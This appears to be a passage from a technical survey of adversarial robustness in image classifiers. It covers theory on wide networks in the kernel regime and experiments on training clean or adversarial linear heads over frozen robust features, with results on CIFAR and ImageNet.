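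In another test with full-size images and perturbations of length 0.2, they varied the limit on how far the weights could move. Robust accuracy was near zero when the limit was below about 25/√m, and just above that threshold adversarial training produced networks that withstood every PGD attack. At width m = 1,000 the threshold is 0.79, under 3% of a weight vector's starting length. They tried no other attack, so the robust accuracy measured above the threshold is only an upper bound on the true value.

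### A signal that random features cannot isolate

A larger head could outweigh the random starting function, but Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove in *Feature Purification* that on some data even a head of unlimited size is not enough. Each input in their data combines d fixed, perpendicular directions, with only about k of the d coefficients nonzero and k much smaller than d. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients, with weights of similar size.

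As a simplified example, suppose d = 10,000 and k = 100, each active coefficient is 0.1 or −0.1 at random, and the label is the sign of their sum. The sum typically has a magnitude of about 1. A linear classifier that adds all the coordinates is accurate on clean data. But an attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.0002 changes its score by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2, which is enough to reverse most predictions.

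A classifier that ignores every coordinate smaller than 0.05 in absolute value is much harder to fool. The 9,900 inactive coordinates no longer affect the score, so the same attack changes it by about 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02. Two hidden units per coordinate z can do this filtering by computing max(0, z − 0.05) − max(0, −z − 0.05), which is zero whenever |z| is below 0.05.

Random hidden units can't easily do the same. Each one applies its threshold to w·x, a random mixture of all the coordinates, and the size of the mixture gives almost no information about whether one particular coordinate is near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that if the width of their two-layer network is polynomial in d, every linear head on its initial tangent features has a robust error of at least about one half on this data, as bad as guessing, under an ℓ∞ attack of size 1/k^100. Training the head adversarially therefore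 can't help. Polynomials of any constant degree fail in the same way, even though a linear classifier separates the clean data perfectly.

The theorem describes an extreme limit. An ℓ∞ attack of size 1/k^100 changes the linear classifier's score by about d/k^100, which is negligible unless d is at least about k^100. Even with only two active coefficients, d would have to be about 10³⁰. The example shows that the filtering argument is plausible at ordinary sizes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it holds for a real image dataset.

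A network that learns its features can succeed on the same data. With slightly more than d hidden units, some random weight vectors are weakly aligned with one of the d directions. Clean training strengthens this alignment until such a unit responds mainly to that direction. But it also leaves a small component of every other direction in the unit, with a weight of order k/d.

In the example, the residue has weight 0.01 on each of the other directions. On a clean input, the residue adds about 0.01 to what the unit receives, well below the threshold of 0.05. If an attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.001, the residue adds 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, as much as a real active coefficient. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, because of this residue, clean training ends with near-perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. One perturbation direction per class is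 enough to fool the network, and these directions don't depend on the network's random start.

Adversarial training removes most of the residue. The weight vectors change very little, but the network becomes robust to ℓ2 perturbations almost as large as 1/√k. If training uses a one-step gradient attack, the guarantee covers every attack of that size. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification. They report a similar pattern in a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to above 42% while the weights stayed close to the cleanly trained ones.

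In the two-layer model, only the first layer is trained and the output weights are fixed at 1, which is the reverse of training a head on frozen features. The lower bound applies to random first-layer weights, so it does not settle what a retrained head could do with first-layer weights learned by clean training.

Learning features does not by itself make a network robust. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study images made of patches, where a few patches carry a strong feature of the class and many carry a weak one. They prove that clean training of a small convolutional network mainly learns the weak, non-robust features, because together they contribute more to the training signal. Adversarial training suppresses the weak features and strengthens the strong, robust ones.

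### When adversarial training near the start succeeds

Near its random start, a wide network is almost linear in its weights, so the outer problem of adversarial training is almost convex, as it is for any frozen feature map. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) use this in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* to prove convergence. They treat the attack as an opponent that chooses a new loss function at each step. Standard results on online learning hold however the opponent chooses, and they imply that gradient descent does almost as well as the best fixed weights near the start.

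At some point in training, the loss under the training attack is therefore at most slightly above the lowest worst-case loss in that region. If the training attack is PGD, the guarantee doesn't cover stronger attacks. It also applies only to the training examples.

The lowest worst-case loss could itself be high. Gao and colleagues address this by assuming that some function in the class defined by the initial kernel comes close to the correct label everywhere in the ball around each training example. This holds if the kernel is universal, meaning its functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, and if balls with different labels don't overlap. But the function may need very large weights, so the distance R that the weights must move can grow exponentially with the input dimension. The paper's width bound for a two-layer network grows as R⁴.

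They also show that robust fitting needs more capacity. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. A class that can fit any labels on n well-separated points, and keep them fixed throughout the balls around those points, must have a VC dimension of at least order n·d. Without the attack, a neural network needs a VC dimension of only about n·log n. The VC dimension of a linear head is at most the number of features, so a frozen feature map must supply at least order n·d features to fit arbitrary labels robustly. Real labels are far from arbitrary, so far fewer features may be enough.

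Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, replaced the assumption with a proof for well-separated data. Their training inputs have length 1 and lie at least δ apart, and the attacker may move each by an ℓ2 distance of ρ, less than δ/2. The robust function they construct is

f*(x) = Σ yᵢ·q(xᵢ·x)

where q is a polynomial close to 1 when x is within ρ of xᵢ and close to 0 when x is further away than δ − ρ. At a perturbed copy of the training input xᵢ, only the term for xᵢ matters, and the function returns yᵢ. A wide network can approximate f* without moving its weights far, and adversarial training does almost as well as that network.

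For a fixed separation, the required width is polynomial in the dimension and the number of examples, but the polynomial can still be enormous. With 50,000 examples, a separation of 1.22 (typical of random high-dimensional inputs in this setting), ρ = 0.05 and a target loss of 0.1, the formulas allow q to have degree 296 and coefficients of around 2^1800.

The construction also shows why low worst-case training loss is little evidence of good performance on new inputs. The function f* memorizes the training examples and the balls around them, but at inputs far from all of them it is close to zero, whatever the correct label is. Adversarial training may not end at f*, but the proof does not rule out its ending at a function that does worse on test data.

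### How large the head may become

Wang and colleagues suggest that their theorem may refute the assumption that Gao and colleagues make. They treat the remaining differences between the two networks as potentially unimportant, but the starting weights matter. Gao and colleagues start their two-layer network with pairs of identical hidden units whose output weights have opposite signs, so its output and slope are initially zero everywhere. The vulnerability proof depends on a starting slope of order √d, so it doesn't apply to this network.

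Suppose a unit vector u separates two classes, with u·x = 0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other. If every weight vector in the paired network moves by c/√m along u or −u, according to the sign of its output weight, the output becomes roughly (c/2)·u·x, because about half of the hidden units are active on any input. An ℓ2 attacker then needs a perturbation of length 0.5 to change the prediction, whatever the dimension, even though no weight vector has moved further than Wang and colleagues allow. Without the pairing, the random starting function remains after the same movement, and a perturbation of order 1/√d is again enough to change the prediction. Centered training, which subtracts the starting output, has the same effect as the pairing.

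Zhang and colleagues do not start at zero, but they let the head grow larger. If we rescale their network so that its starting weights are standard normal, its predictions stay the same and the two results become comparable. Each weight vector may then move by R/m^(1/6), which is far more than C₀/√m when m is large. Training can change the output by up to R·m^(1/3), which outweighs a random slope of √d once m is well above d^1.5.

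The features still barely change, because a hidden unit can switch on or off at a given input only if |w·x| was initially smaller than the distance its weights moved. The fraction of units for which this holds is of order R/m^(1/6), which shrinks to zero as the network gets wider. A wide network can therefore keep its tangent features almost fixed while its head grows large enough to outweigh the random function.

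The same calculation affects how to interpret the threshold of 25/√m in the digit experiment, which Wang and colleagues take to suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. At width 1,000, weights that move by 0.79 could switch up to 57% of the hidden units at a given input, so the features may have changed. If the threshold also held at width 100,000, the distance would be 0.079 and at most 6% of the units could switch. Wang and colleagues' theorem limits small heads that carry a random starting function. Of the two impossibility results, only Allen-Zhu and Li's identifies the features as the cause.

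### Keeping only the robust parts of the kernel

On real images, removing the random starting output does not make a cleanly trained head robust. Tsilivis and Kempe trained wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime to tell cars from airplanes in CIFAR-10, and subtracted the starting output before attacking them. By the end of training, one-step attacks of size 8/255 reduced their accuracy to 0%. Attacks computed from the infinite-width kernel and the training data, without access to the networks' weights, lowered accuracy just as much.

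To find the cause, they split the kernel model into separate functions. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training examples, with eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ, and let Y be the vector of training labels. A model trained to convergence with squared loss is the sum of the functions

fᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) · K(x, X)ᵀvᵢ · (vᵢᵀY)

where K(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and the training examples. Each fᵢ, called an eigenfeature below, is a classifier in its own right, so its accuracy can be measured with and without an attack. Those with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label well on clean images and failed under attack.

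A simple defence could therefore be to rank the eigenfeatures by their accuracy under attack and keep only the best. Tsilivis and Kempe built a series of models, adding one eigenfeature at a time from most to least robust. For cars and airplanes, this gave some robustness, which was highest at an intermediate number of eigenfeatures. For the ten classes of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3, no model was both usefully accurate and robust. They concluded that the robust features of a cleanly trained model are unlikely to be enough, and that training needs something like adversarial examples.

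The test doesn't show what adversarial head training could achieve on the same kernel. Selection keeps or drops each eigenfeature, and those it keeps retain their weights from clean training. Adversarial training can set the head's weights to any values, including ones that make an attack's effects on two fragile eigenfeatures cancel. Ranking eigenfeatures one at a time would miss such a pair.

### When to stop training

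Gradient descent fits the eigenfeatures with large eigenvalues first. With squared loss and n examples, after training time t it has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−λt/n) of the component with eigenvalue λ. At t = 10, a component with λ/n = 1 is almost completely fitted, and one with λ/n = 0.001 is 1% fitted. Stopping early therefore keeps most of the fragile eigenfeatures out of a model trained on clean examples.

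Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, prove that this can be the best possible strategy for regression. The target is a smooth function f* of d inputs, observed with noise, and the attacker may move a test input by an ℓ2 distance of r. If f* has smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives it has, no method can guarantee an adversarial risk that shrinks faster than

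r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

up to constant factors. The first term is the price of the attack, since even the true function changes when its input moves. A very wide network that starts at zero output, trains only on clean data and stops at the right time achieves this rate. The proof requires s to exceed d/2, which for 28 × 28 images would mean a target with more than 392 derivatives.

Training to convergence undoes the benefit. The network then fits every noisy label exactly, and a ball of radius r around a test input contains on the order of n·r^d training inputs. The attacker can move the test input to whichever of these has the most extreme noise. The largest of N Gaussian noise values grows like √(2·ln N) times their standard deviation, so the squared error under attack grows at least in proportion to ln(n·r^d). More data makes the attack stronger because it puts more noisy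 points within reach. Hou and colleagues prove that this harm is present by training time n^(1 + 6/d).

They extend this to a kernel with an added narrow spike, designed so that a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well on average. The model's ordinary error goes to zero as the amount of data grows, but its adversarial risk diverges. In experiments on two synthetic datasets and one medical dataset with ten input variables, adversarial risk first fell during training and then rose.

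This mechanism is a low-dimensional effect. With d = 784 and r = 0.1, a dataset would need 10^784 examples for n·r^d to reach 1. By contrast, the vulnerability that Wang and colleagues describe needs a smaller perturbation as d grows, and it requires no label noise.

Adversarial training still requires early stopping. According to Hou and colleagues, Fu and Wang showed in 2025 that prolonged adversarial training makes wide networks in the kernel regime less robust. This is compatible with the convergence theorems, which concern the loss on training examples.

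The assumptions behind these results differ in almost every respect. The table's limits on movement apply to networks whose hidden weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution at the start.

| Result | Width m | Weight movement | Data | Attack | Head training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: not robust | About d^2.4 to exp(d^0.24) | C₀/√m per hidden unit | Any inputs of length 1 | ℓ2, about 1/√d | Clean or adversarial |
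| Allen-Zhu and Li: not robust | Polynomial in d | Any linear head | Sparse combinations of d directions | ℓ∞, 1/k^100 | Clean or adversarial |
| Gao and colleagues: low training loss (two layers) | At least order R⁴ | R in total | Training set that a kernel function fits robustly | Any, if balls with different labels are disjoint | Adversarial |
| Zhang and colleagues: low training loss | Polynomial in d and n for fixed separation | R/m^(1/6) per hidden unit | Training inputs at least δ apart | ℓ2, below δ/2 | Adversarial |
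| Tsilivis and Kempe: selection helps on two classes only | Infinite | None, fixed kernel | Digits; cars and airplanes | ℓ∞, 0.3 and 8/255 | Clean, on selected eigenfeatures |
| Hou and colleagues: robust only if stopped early | Very large | Negligible change in kernel | Smooth target with noise, fixed d | ℓ2, radius r | Clean |

Loo and colleagues directly measured how robust an adversarially trained head on the initial kernel is on new photographs, which none of the results above determines.

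## Retraining the last layer of a robust network on clean images

An experimenter can also freeze the features of an adversarially trained network and train a new head on clean images. The head is trained without adversarial examples, so any robustness comes from the features. When this works, one compute-intensive round of adversarial training can serve many later tasks, each of which needs only ordinary linear probing.

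### How far back clean retraining can go

*Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) started with two wide residual networks trained adversarially with PGD at ε = 8/255, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Under a 20-step PGD attack at the same ε, their accuracies were 45.84% and 22.76%. The same architecture trained on clean images fell to 0% on both datasets.

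Shafahi and colleagues divided each robust network into 17 blocks. In each run they reset the last k blocks to random values and retrained those blocks on clean images for 20,000 steps, with the earlier blocks frozen. Retraining only the last few blocks did not reduce robustness, and robust accuracy rose slightly above the original level when they retrained just the final batch normalization and fully connected layers. As k grew, robust accuracy suddenly collapsed. They concluded that a robust network's robustness comes mainly from its deep features, and that clean training destroys those features once it can change enough of them.

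A layer's distance from the output does not determine how much it matters for robustness, however. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, tuned one layer at a time on clean CIFAR-10 images, starting from an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Tuning a layer in the second of the four stages preserved the network's robustness, while tuning one in the fourth stage, much nearer the head, gave the worst trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. They found the layer that could be tuned without harming robustness by measuring how much the adversarial loss rises when each layer's weights change in the worst direction by up to 10% of their norm.

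### Moving robust features to a new task

Shafahi and colleagues then froze the whole feature map and trained a linear head for a different task. In their last two tests, the source dataset was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Features trained on | Head trained on | ε | Clean accuracy, standard features | Clean accuracy, robust features | Robust accuracy, robust features |
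|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05% | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66% | 41.59% | 11.63% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The same half | 8/255 | 80.20% | 64.96% | 25.16% |
| Half the classes of CIFAR-100 | The other half | 8/255 | 71.44% | 58.48% | 15.86% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49% | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84% | 68.88% | 15.21% |

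With standard features, robust accuracy never exceeded 0.05%. Robust features therefore retain some protection on new tasks, but lose much of it. The most direct evidence is the CIFAR-100 split, where the same frozen features gave a robust accuracy of 25.16% on the classes used to train them and 15.86% on the other classes.

Shafahi and colleagues average these two results to get 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy. They judge that this clean accuracy matches that of a network trained adversarially on all 100 classes, which reached 59.87% clean and 22.76% robust accuracy. The comparison favors the frozen features, because each head trained on them classified images into only 50 classes, while the full network classified them into 100.

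The ImageNet results need a similar adjustment, because telling ten classes apart is far easier than telling 1,000 apart. The source network, a ResNet-50, had about 27% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and Shafahi and colleagues observe that the CIFAR-10 classifier keeps most of this. Robust accuracy fell to 22.66%, while clean accuracy rose from 59.05% to 88.33% with the change of task. When they trained the same architecture adversarially on CIFAR-10 from end to end, it reached 53.11% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 15.21% with the frozen features and 29.54% with end-to-end training. The frozen features thus gave about half the robust accuracy of full adversarial training, or less, although their clean accuracy was considerably higher.

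Robust features lowered clean accuracy in all these tests, by up to 15 points, but they don't always do so. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained linear heads on ImageNet features for 12 datasets and chose the best architecture and training ε for each. Robust features matched or beat standard ones on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.50% with robust features and 81.29% with standard ones. Salman and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, so their results don't show how robust these heads were.

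As a compromise between freezing the features and retraining them, Shafahi and colleagues also trained every layer on clean images but penalized the distance between the new penultimate features and the original ones. In transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, a moderate penalty gave 79.35% clean and 17.61% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy was seven points higher than with frozen features, and robust accuracy was almost the same. With a negligible penalty, clean accuracy rose to 89.07% and robust accuracy fell to 0.61%.

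### Small datasets and deeper heads

Frozen robust features work best relative to the alternatives when labelled images are scarce. Shafahi and colleagues compared three methods on subsets of CIFAR-100 with different numbers of images per class: retraining only the last layer of a robust ImageNet network on clean images, adversarially training a new network from scratch, and adversarially fine-tuning the ImageNet network on the new task. With very few images per class, retraining the last layer gave the highest clean and robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy, but it took three times as long and remained less accurate on clean images.

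The paper doesn't make clear how much of the network the adversarial fine-tuning changed. The main text compares it to earlier work on adversarially training pretrained networks, while the appendix seems to describe training only the last layer. If so, the experiment compared last layers trained on clean and adversarial images, using the same features, and the adversarially trained layer needed a reasonable amount of data to become the more robust one.

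A linear head on the ImageNet features reached only 88.84% training accuracy on CIFAR-100, so Shafahi and colleagues tried adding one or more hidden layers of 2,048 units each. One hidden layer was enough to reach 100% training accuracy, but it did not improve accuracy on new images.

The deeper heads also appeared to gain robustness under PGD, even on standard features, where robust accuracy rose from 0.00% with a linear head to 0.31% with three hidden layers and 6.61% with five. Shafahi and colleagues suspected gradient masking, since a head that fits its data perfectly can saturate the cross-entropy loss. They switched to the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, whose loss uses the class scores directly and does not saturate. Under CW, the deep heads' robust accuracy on standard features fell to 0.00%, but deeper heads on robust features kept their robustness.

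A stronger attack reveals a small loss of robustness. *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) trained robust feature maps without labels, fitted heads on clean images, and tested them with GAMA, an attack that gives results close to AutoAttack's in less time. On ProFeAT's own CIFAR-10 features, replacing a linear head with a two-layer one raised clean accuracy from 87.44% to 89.37% and lowered robust accuracy from 52.24% to 50.00%. The same trade-off appeared on CIFAR-100 and with features from an earlier method. Evidently, a more flexible head trained on clean images can use more of the fragile information that robust features still contain.

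### When a clean head gives up robustness

Even a linear head can find a lot of it. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, set out to check whether clean retraining is as harmless as Shafahi and colleagues had found with one architecture. They trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially against ℓ2 attacks of several sizes, froze the features, and retrained the linear layer from scratch for 15 epochs on clean images from the same dataset. They then attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at the ε used in its training. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

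| ε (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy, original head | Clean accuracy, retrained head | Robust accuracy, original head | Robust accuracy, retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.34% | 88.78% | 68.30% | 67.16% |
| 1 | 80.14% | 82.53% | 51.44% | 46.77% |
| 2 | 64.43% | 72.23% | 33.38% | 20.36% |
| 3 | 59.25% | 67.69% | 22.85% | 8.71% |
| 4 | 46.54% | 56.48% | 16.26% | 4.87% |

At every ε, retraining the head lowered robust accuracy by more than it raised clean accuracy. The pattern was less regular on CIFAR-100, where little changed at ε = 0.5 and 1, but at ε = 4 clean accuracy rose by 12 points and robust accuracy fell from 6.35% to 1.67%. On ImageNet, retraining lowered robust accuracy by about one point at ε = 0.5 and about five points at ε = 5.

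The gains in clean accuracy show that the frozen features contained useful information that the original head did not use. Adversarial training had penalized the head for relying on that information, while clean training did not.

The strength of the adversarial training probably explains much of the disagreement with Shafahi and colleagues. Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.25%, which falls between those of the networks that Carletti and colleagues trained at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. Those two networks lost 1.1 and 4.7 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the clean accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' network also fell between those of the two networks with the mildest adversarial training, whose robust accuracy changed by less than 1.1 points. If clean accuracy is a fair guide to how strong the adversarial training was, Shafahi and colleagues tested only the range in which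 Carletti and colleagues also found modest losses.

The example of one strong feature and 100 weak ones shows why ε should matter so much. If the attacker can move each feature by only 0.02, well below the weak features' mean of 0.1, nearly everything that helps on clean data also helps under attack. The clean head is then 89.6% accurate under attack, and the best possible linear head is 89.7% accurate. At the earlier ε of 0.2, the clean head was 44% accurate and the best linear head 79%.

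The studies also differ in attack norm and network size. Greater size alone does not eliminate the loss of robustness. At ε = 5 on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 lost 23% of its robust accuracy after clean retraining, a ResNet-50 lost 20%, and a ResNet-50 of double width lost 17%. The norm is harder to rule out as an explanation for the different results, because Carletti and colleagues retrained heads only for ℓ2 attacks and Shafahi and colleagues used only ℓ∞ attacks.

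Addepalli and colleagues provide further evidence for ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 8/255. Their wide residual network, trained on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, had 60.22% clean accuracy and 28.67% accuracy under 20-step PGD. With a linear head trained on clean images, the figures were 59.87% and 28.86%. Under AutoAttack, the clean head's accuracy was 25.72%, and a similar CIFAR-10 classifier's was 51.59%. Clean heads on robust features can thus remain robust under AutoAttack, a much more reliable test than PGD, which was the main attack in the other two studies.

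When features are trained without labels, robustness can depend more on how the head is trained. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) compares clean and adversarial linear heads on several adversarially pretrained feature maps for CIFAR-10. For most of these, the adversarial head was much more robust under PGD. With AdvCL, the paper's own method, the adversarial head was only slightly better, and even the clean head beat the adversarial heads of every other self-supervised method compared.

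Training the head adversarially, which researchers have also tried on pretrained vision transformers, works only if some of the frozen features are already robust. When Addepalli and colleagues adversarially trained a linear head on a standard network's features for CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy stayed at 0%.

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) finds that, on sparse data similar to those of Allen-Zhu and Li, a clean head for a later task inherits the features' robustness if adversarial pretraining purifies them so fully that each hidden unit responds to only one underlying direction. Clean pretraining can reach its lowest possible loss and still produce features that give a fragile head. The losses that Carletti and colleagues measured suggest that the features of real networks are not purified this fully, at least when ε is large.

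### A bound on the loss from feature displacement

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves two results that connect the robustness of a linear head to the stability of its features. Both hold regardless of how the head and the features were trained.

Let Δ = φ(x + δ) − φ(x) be the change that an attack makes to the features, and let Wᵢ be the row of W for class i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no score changes by more than

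m = maxᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖₂ · ‖Δ‖₂

With scores sⱼ and correct class y, the cross-entropy loss is log(Σ exp(sⱼ)) − s_y. If no score changes by more than m, neither of the two terms changes by more than m, and the loss rises by at most 2m. Taking the worst attack on each of n inputs and averaging gives the first theorem in its finite-sample form:

average adversarial loss − average clean loss ≤ 2 · maxᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖₂ · S

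where

S = (1/n) · Σₖ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(xₖ + δ) − φ(xₖ)‖₂

Nern and colleagues call S the adversarial sensitivity score. It is the average distance an attacker can move the features. Computing it requires only unlabelled images, so an experimenter can do it before training a head.

The full theorem also covers new inputs. If the loss never exceeds C and the n inputs are independent of the trained model, then with probability at least 1 − ρ, the expected gap exceeds the bound by at most C·√(ln(2/ρ)/(2n)). For 10,000 test images and ρ = 0.05, this term is about 0.014C.

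Under the bound, the two ways to limit the damage from an attack are to use a smaller head or more stable features. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) aims for more stable features by penalizing the largest singular value of every hidden layer's weight matrix, which limits how much each layer can stretch a perturbation. The penalty excludes the last layer because later users will replace it. In tests on transfer learning and self-supervised learning, the penalty improved clean accuracy and robustness.

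### When a single prediction is safe

The second theorem concerns one input at a time. Suppose the model predicts class y, and consider any other class j. After the attack, the gap between their scores is

f(x)_y − f(x)_j + (W_y − W_j)·Δ ≥ f(x)_y − f(x)_j − ‖W_y − W_j‖₂ · ‖Δ‖₂

The gap stays positive if the features move by less than the original gap divided by ‖W_y − W_j‖₂. The prediction cannot change if this holds for every other class:

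max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ < min over j ≠ y of (f(x)_y − f(x)_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

For example, suppose there are two features, the predicted class scores 2 higher than another class, and the difference between their weight vectors is (3, 4). This vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the prediction can't switch to that class if the features move by less than 2/5 = 0.4. A move of exactly 0.4 in the worst direction, (−0.24, −0.32), changes the gap by 3 × (−0.24) + 4 × (−0.32) = −2, which reduces it to zero.

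The class with the second-highest score does not always set the limit. A class that trails the top class by 3 allows a movement of only 0.3 if the two classes' weight vectors are a distance of 10 apart.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the features in the example move by (4, −3), they travel a distance of 5, more than twelve times the limit. But the gap changes by 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so the prediction is as secure as before. The condition considers only how far the features can move, while only movement along (3, 4) changes the gap. An input can also meet the condition and be misclassified, since the condition guarantees only that the prediction stays the same. Work on speech models also pairs a large margin with stable features.

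### How loose the guarantees are

Nern and colleagues tested both theorems on two adversarially trained networks, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. They trained linear heads on clean images from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). They attacked the CIFAR-100 network at ε = 8/255 and the ImageNet network at only 1/255. The table's bound on the loss gap follows from their reported weight norms and sensitivity scores.

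| Features from | Head for | Sensitivity score | Loss gap | Bound on loss gap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Inputs meeting criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 8.6 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.80 | 19 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.47 | 6.5 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 60 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
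| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.4 | 213 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.14 | 7.7 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The bound was between 12 and 55 times the actual loss gap. Even the smallest bounds are not very informative, since a classifier that gives each of ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3. Most of the slack probably comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which assumes that the features move along a weight vector. With 500 features, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given vector, so a large movement may hardly change the scores.

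All the inputs that met the criterion withstood the attack. This is a consistency check and does not certify robustness. Nern and colleagues estimated the largest feature movement with PGD, which can underestimate it, so some inputs may have met the criterion only because the estimate was too low. Proving that a particular image is robust would require an upper bound on how far its features can move.

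The robust accuracies should also be treated with caution. For transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Nern and colleagues report 42.2% and Shafahi and colleagues report 17.70%, with almost the same clean accuracy. A better source network may explain some of the difference. But Nern and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and they chose a step size of 0.7ε because it moved the features furthest. That step size may not be the best one for fooling a classifier.

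Nern and colleagues also trained the heads with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, as the first theorem suggests. For CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-100 features, the largest row norm fell from 4.4 to 2.1 and the loss gap from 0.74 to 0.46. The gap shrank or stayed the same in all six cases. But a smaller loss gap may not mean fewer successful attacks. Dividing every weight by ten divides the bound by ten and leaves every prediction unchanged, with or without an attack. This rescaling does not affect the per-input criterion, because the score gaps and the weight differences shrink together. Robust accuracy would show whether the penalty made predictions harder to change, but the comparison reports only losses.

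### Why ImageNet features failed on small images

Almost no CIFAR-10 image met the criterion on ImageNet features because the attacker could move those features a long way. The sensitivity score was 1.27 on ImageNet images and 15.7 on CIFAR-10, so an average CIFAR-10 image needed a score gap more than 15 times the length of the weight difference to meet the criterion. On Intel Image, whose photographs look more like ImageNet's, the sensitivity score was 2.75 and more than half of the inputs met the criterion.

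Nern and colleagues attribute this to the shift from ImageNet photographs to small images enlarged from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels. Enlargement turns each original pixel into a block of 64 pixels, a pattern rare in the network's training images. An attacker who perturbs the enlarged image also has far more freedom than one who perturbs the original.

They repeated the experiment with less enlargement:

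| Enlarged to | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Inputs meeting criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 128 × 128 | 12.7 | 86% | 57% | 0.2% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2 | 64% | 48% | 0.1% |

At 128 × 128, the head withstood the attack on 57% of the images, but only 0.2% met the criterion, so failing the criterion is no evidence that an image is vulnerable. The sensitivity score was not a much better guide here, since it fell by only a fifth while robust accuracy more than tripled.

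The score works better as a rough warning. Nern and colleagues expect robustness to carry over if the score is about as low on the new images as on the original ones, and to be lost if the score is many times higher. When they blurred CIFAR-100 images by increasing amounts and trained a new head each time, the score rose from 0.84 to 1.20 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%. Scores are less meaningful to compare between networks because they depend on the scale of the features, and a head can undo that scaling.

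Robustness to attack also carries over to other datasets in networks pretrained without labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that the vulnerability of such networks on ImageNet correlates strongly with the vulnerability of linear heads that use their features on other datasets.

A high score may also mean that freezing is the wrong choice. On CIFAR-100 features, where scores were low, training every layer on clean CIFAR-10 images cut robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%. On ImageNet features at ε = 1/255, the same clean fine-tuning raised it from 15.8% to 38.4%, and training the head first and then every layer raised it to 44.5%. For Fashion-MNIST, that two-step method raised robust accuracy from 0% to 73.9%, although the new training used no adversarial examples.

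## Clean training on a network's learned tangent features

Loo and colleagues trained heads on clean data using all the tangent features of a ResNet-18, not just the penultimate features available to a new last layer. When the features came from an adversarially trained network, the head was more robust under PGD than the network itself. The head was still somewhat robust when the features came from a cleanly trained network, even though that network had no robustness.

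### The two-stage design

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained networks normally for some epochs and then switched to training the networks' linear approximations. Loo and colleagues added adversarial training to this design. They first train a ResNet-18 on either clean or adversarial images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for t epochs, where t is between 0 and 100. This produces the parent network, with parameters θₜ. They then freeze its tangent features and batch normalization averages, and train a linear model on the features for another 100 epochs, using only clean images. Their main experiments use ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 4/255.

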